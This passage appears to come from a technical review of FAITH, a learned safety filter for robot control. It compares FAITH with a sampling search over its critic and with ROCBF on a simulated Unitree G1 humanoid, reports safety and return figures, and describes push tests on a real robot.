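Training the task policy through the filter more than doubled the car's return. For the double integrator, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value made safety collapse, but halving it did not. This fits the steering example, where the correction stops short of the acceptable range if the weight is below a certain value.

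### Comparison with a search of the same critic

The version in the last row of the table searched FAITH's critic at run time, which none of the four competing methods did. It kept the trained task policy and critic and replaced only the correction network. When the critic rejected a proposed action, the program sampled 1,025 actions and executed the acceptable one nearest to the proposal. If none was acceptable, it executed the one with the least predicted harm.

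The search was 18 times slower than the network. It performed equally well on the double integrator, but with the search the car violated its constraint in about 3% of episodes. The car has only two controls, so 1,025 samples cover its action space fairly densely, and coarse sampling probably did not cause the violations. The search may instead have picked actions whose harm the critic underestimated. The task policy had also trained with the correction network, which put the search at a disadvantage.

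A search may still be fast enough despite an 18-fold slowdown, since LatentCBF scores 7,600 candidates in under 10 milliseconds and FAITH's humanoid has 20 milliseconds per control step. The stronger argument against sampling is that random candidates rarely land near a good correction when there are 29 joints. Zhang and colleagues showed that the correction network has an advantage over random sampling in one small task, but they did not test a search on the humanoid. They also did not compare the network with a search along the line from the proposed action to the safety actor's, which needs no more candidates as joints are added. The network's advantage over a well-designed search in high dimensions is therefore untested.

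### The 29-joint humanoid

The humanoid experiments used a simulated Unitree G1, which had to keep its whole body out of protected regions, such as the space occupied by a person. Harm is the greatest depth that any point on the robot reaches inside a region. Falling over does not count as harm. The robot senses the regions with 64 simulated laser beams.

In the first task, the robot starts at rest and must walk at a commanded velocity. Every starting state is recoverable because standing still is safe. In the second task, the robot also receives a push at the start. The baselines are an unfiltered walking policy and the ROCBF filter, which corrects the velocity command given to that policy. A higher ROCBF setting lets the robot approach a region faster. The last column covers only the episodes in which every method failed.

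| Method | Walking: safe | Return | Push: safe | Return | Average peak harm (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| ROCBF, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| ROCBF, setting 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| ROCBF, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| ROCBF, setting 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
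| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

While walking, FAITH failed in 2 of 4,096 episodes and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The two most cautious ROCBF settings were equally safe but earned less return. ROCBF's setting 1 earned about the same return as FAITH but failed in 12 episodes. ROCBF corrected a policy that had not trained with it, so FAITH's advantage may come partly from training through the filter.

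In the push test, FAITH had the highest safety rate, but its lead over the safest ROCBF setting was only 38 episodes out of 4,096, which could be chance. Its return was about 30% lower because the robot gave up its balance to stay out of the protected region. When every method failed, FAITH's average peak harm was 7% lower than the best ROCBF result, a small difference compared with the variation between episodes.

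Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected region. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance without touching the boxes. After a stronger push, it fell away from the boxes and landed on its legs and torso. The training reward penalised contact forces, especially on the head and hands, which probably explains why it landed that way. The researchers did not measure a safety rate in these demonstrations. The real robot's laser scanner updates 10 times a second and the controller acts 50 times a second, so the filter often relies on an old scan. They did not measure how this delay affects safety.
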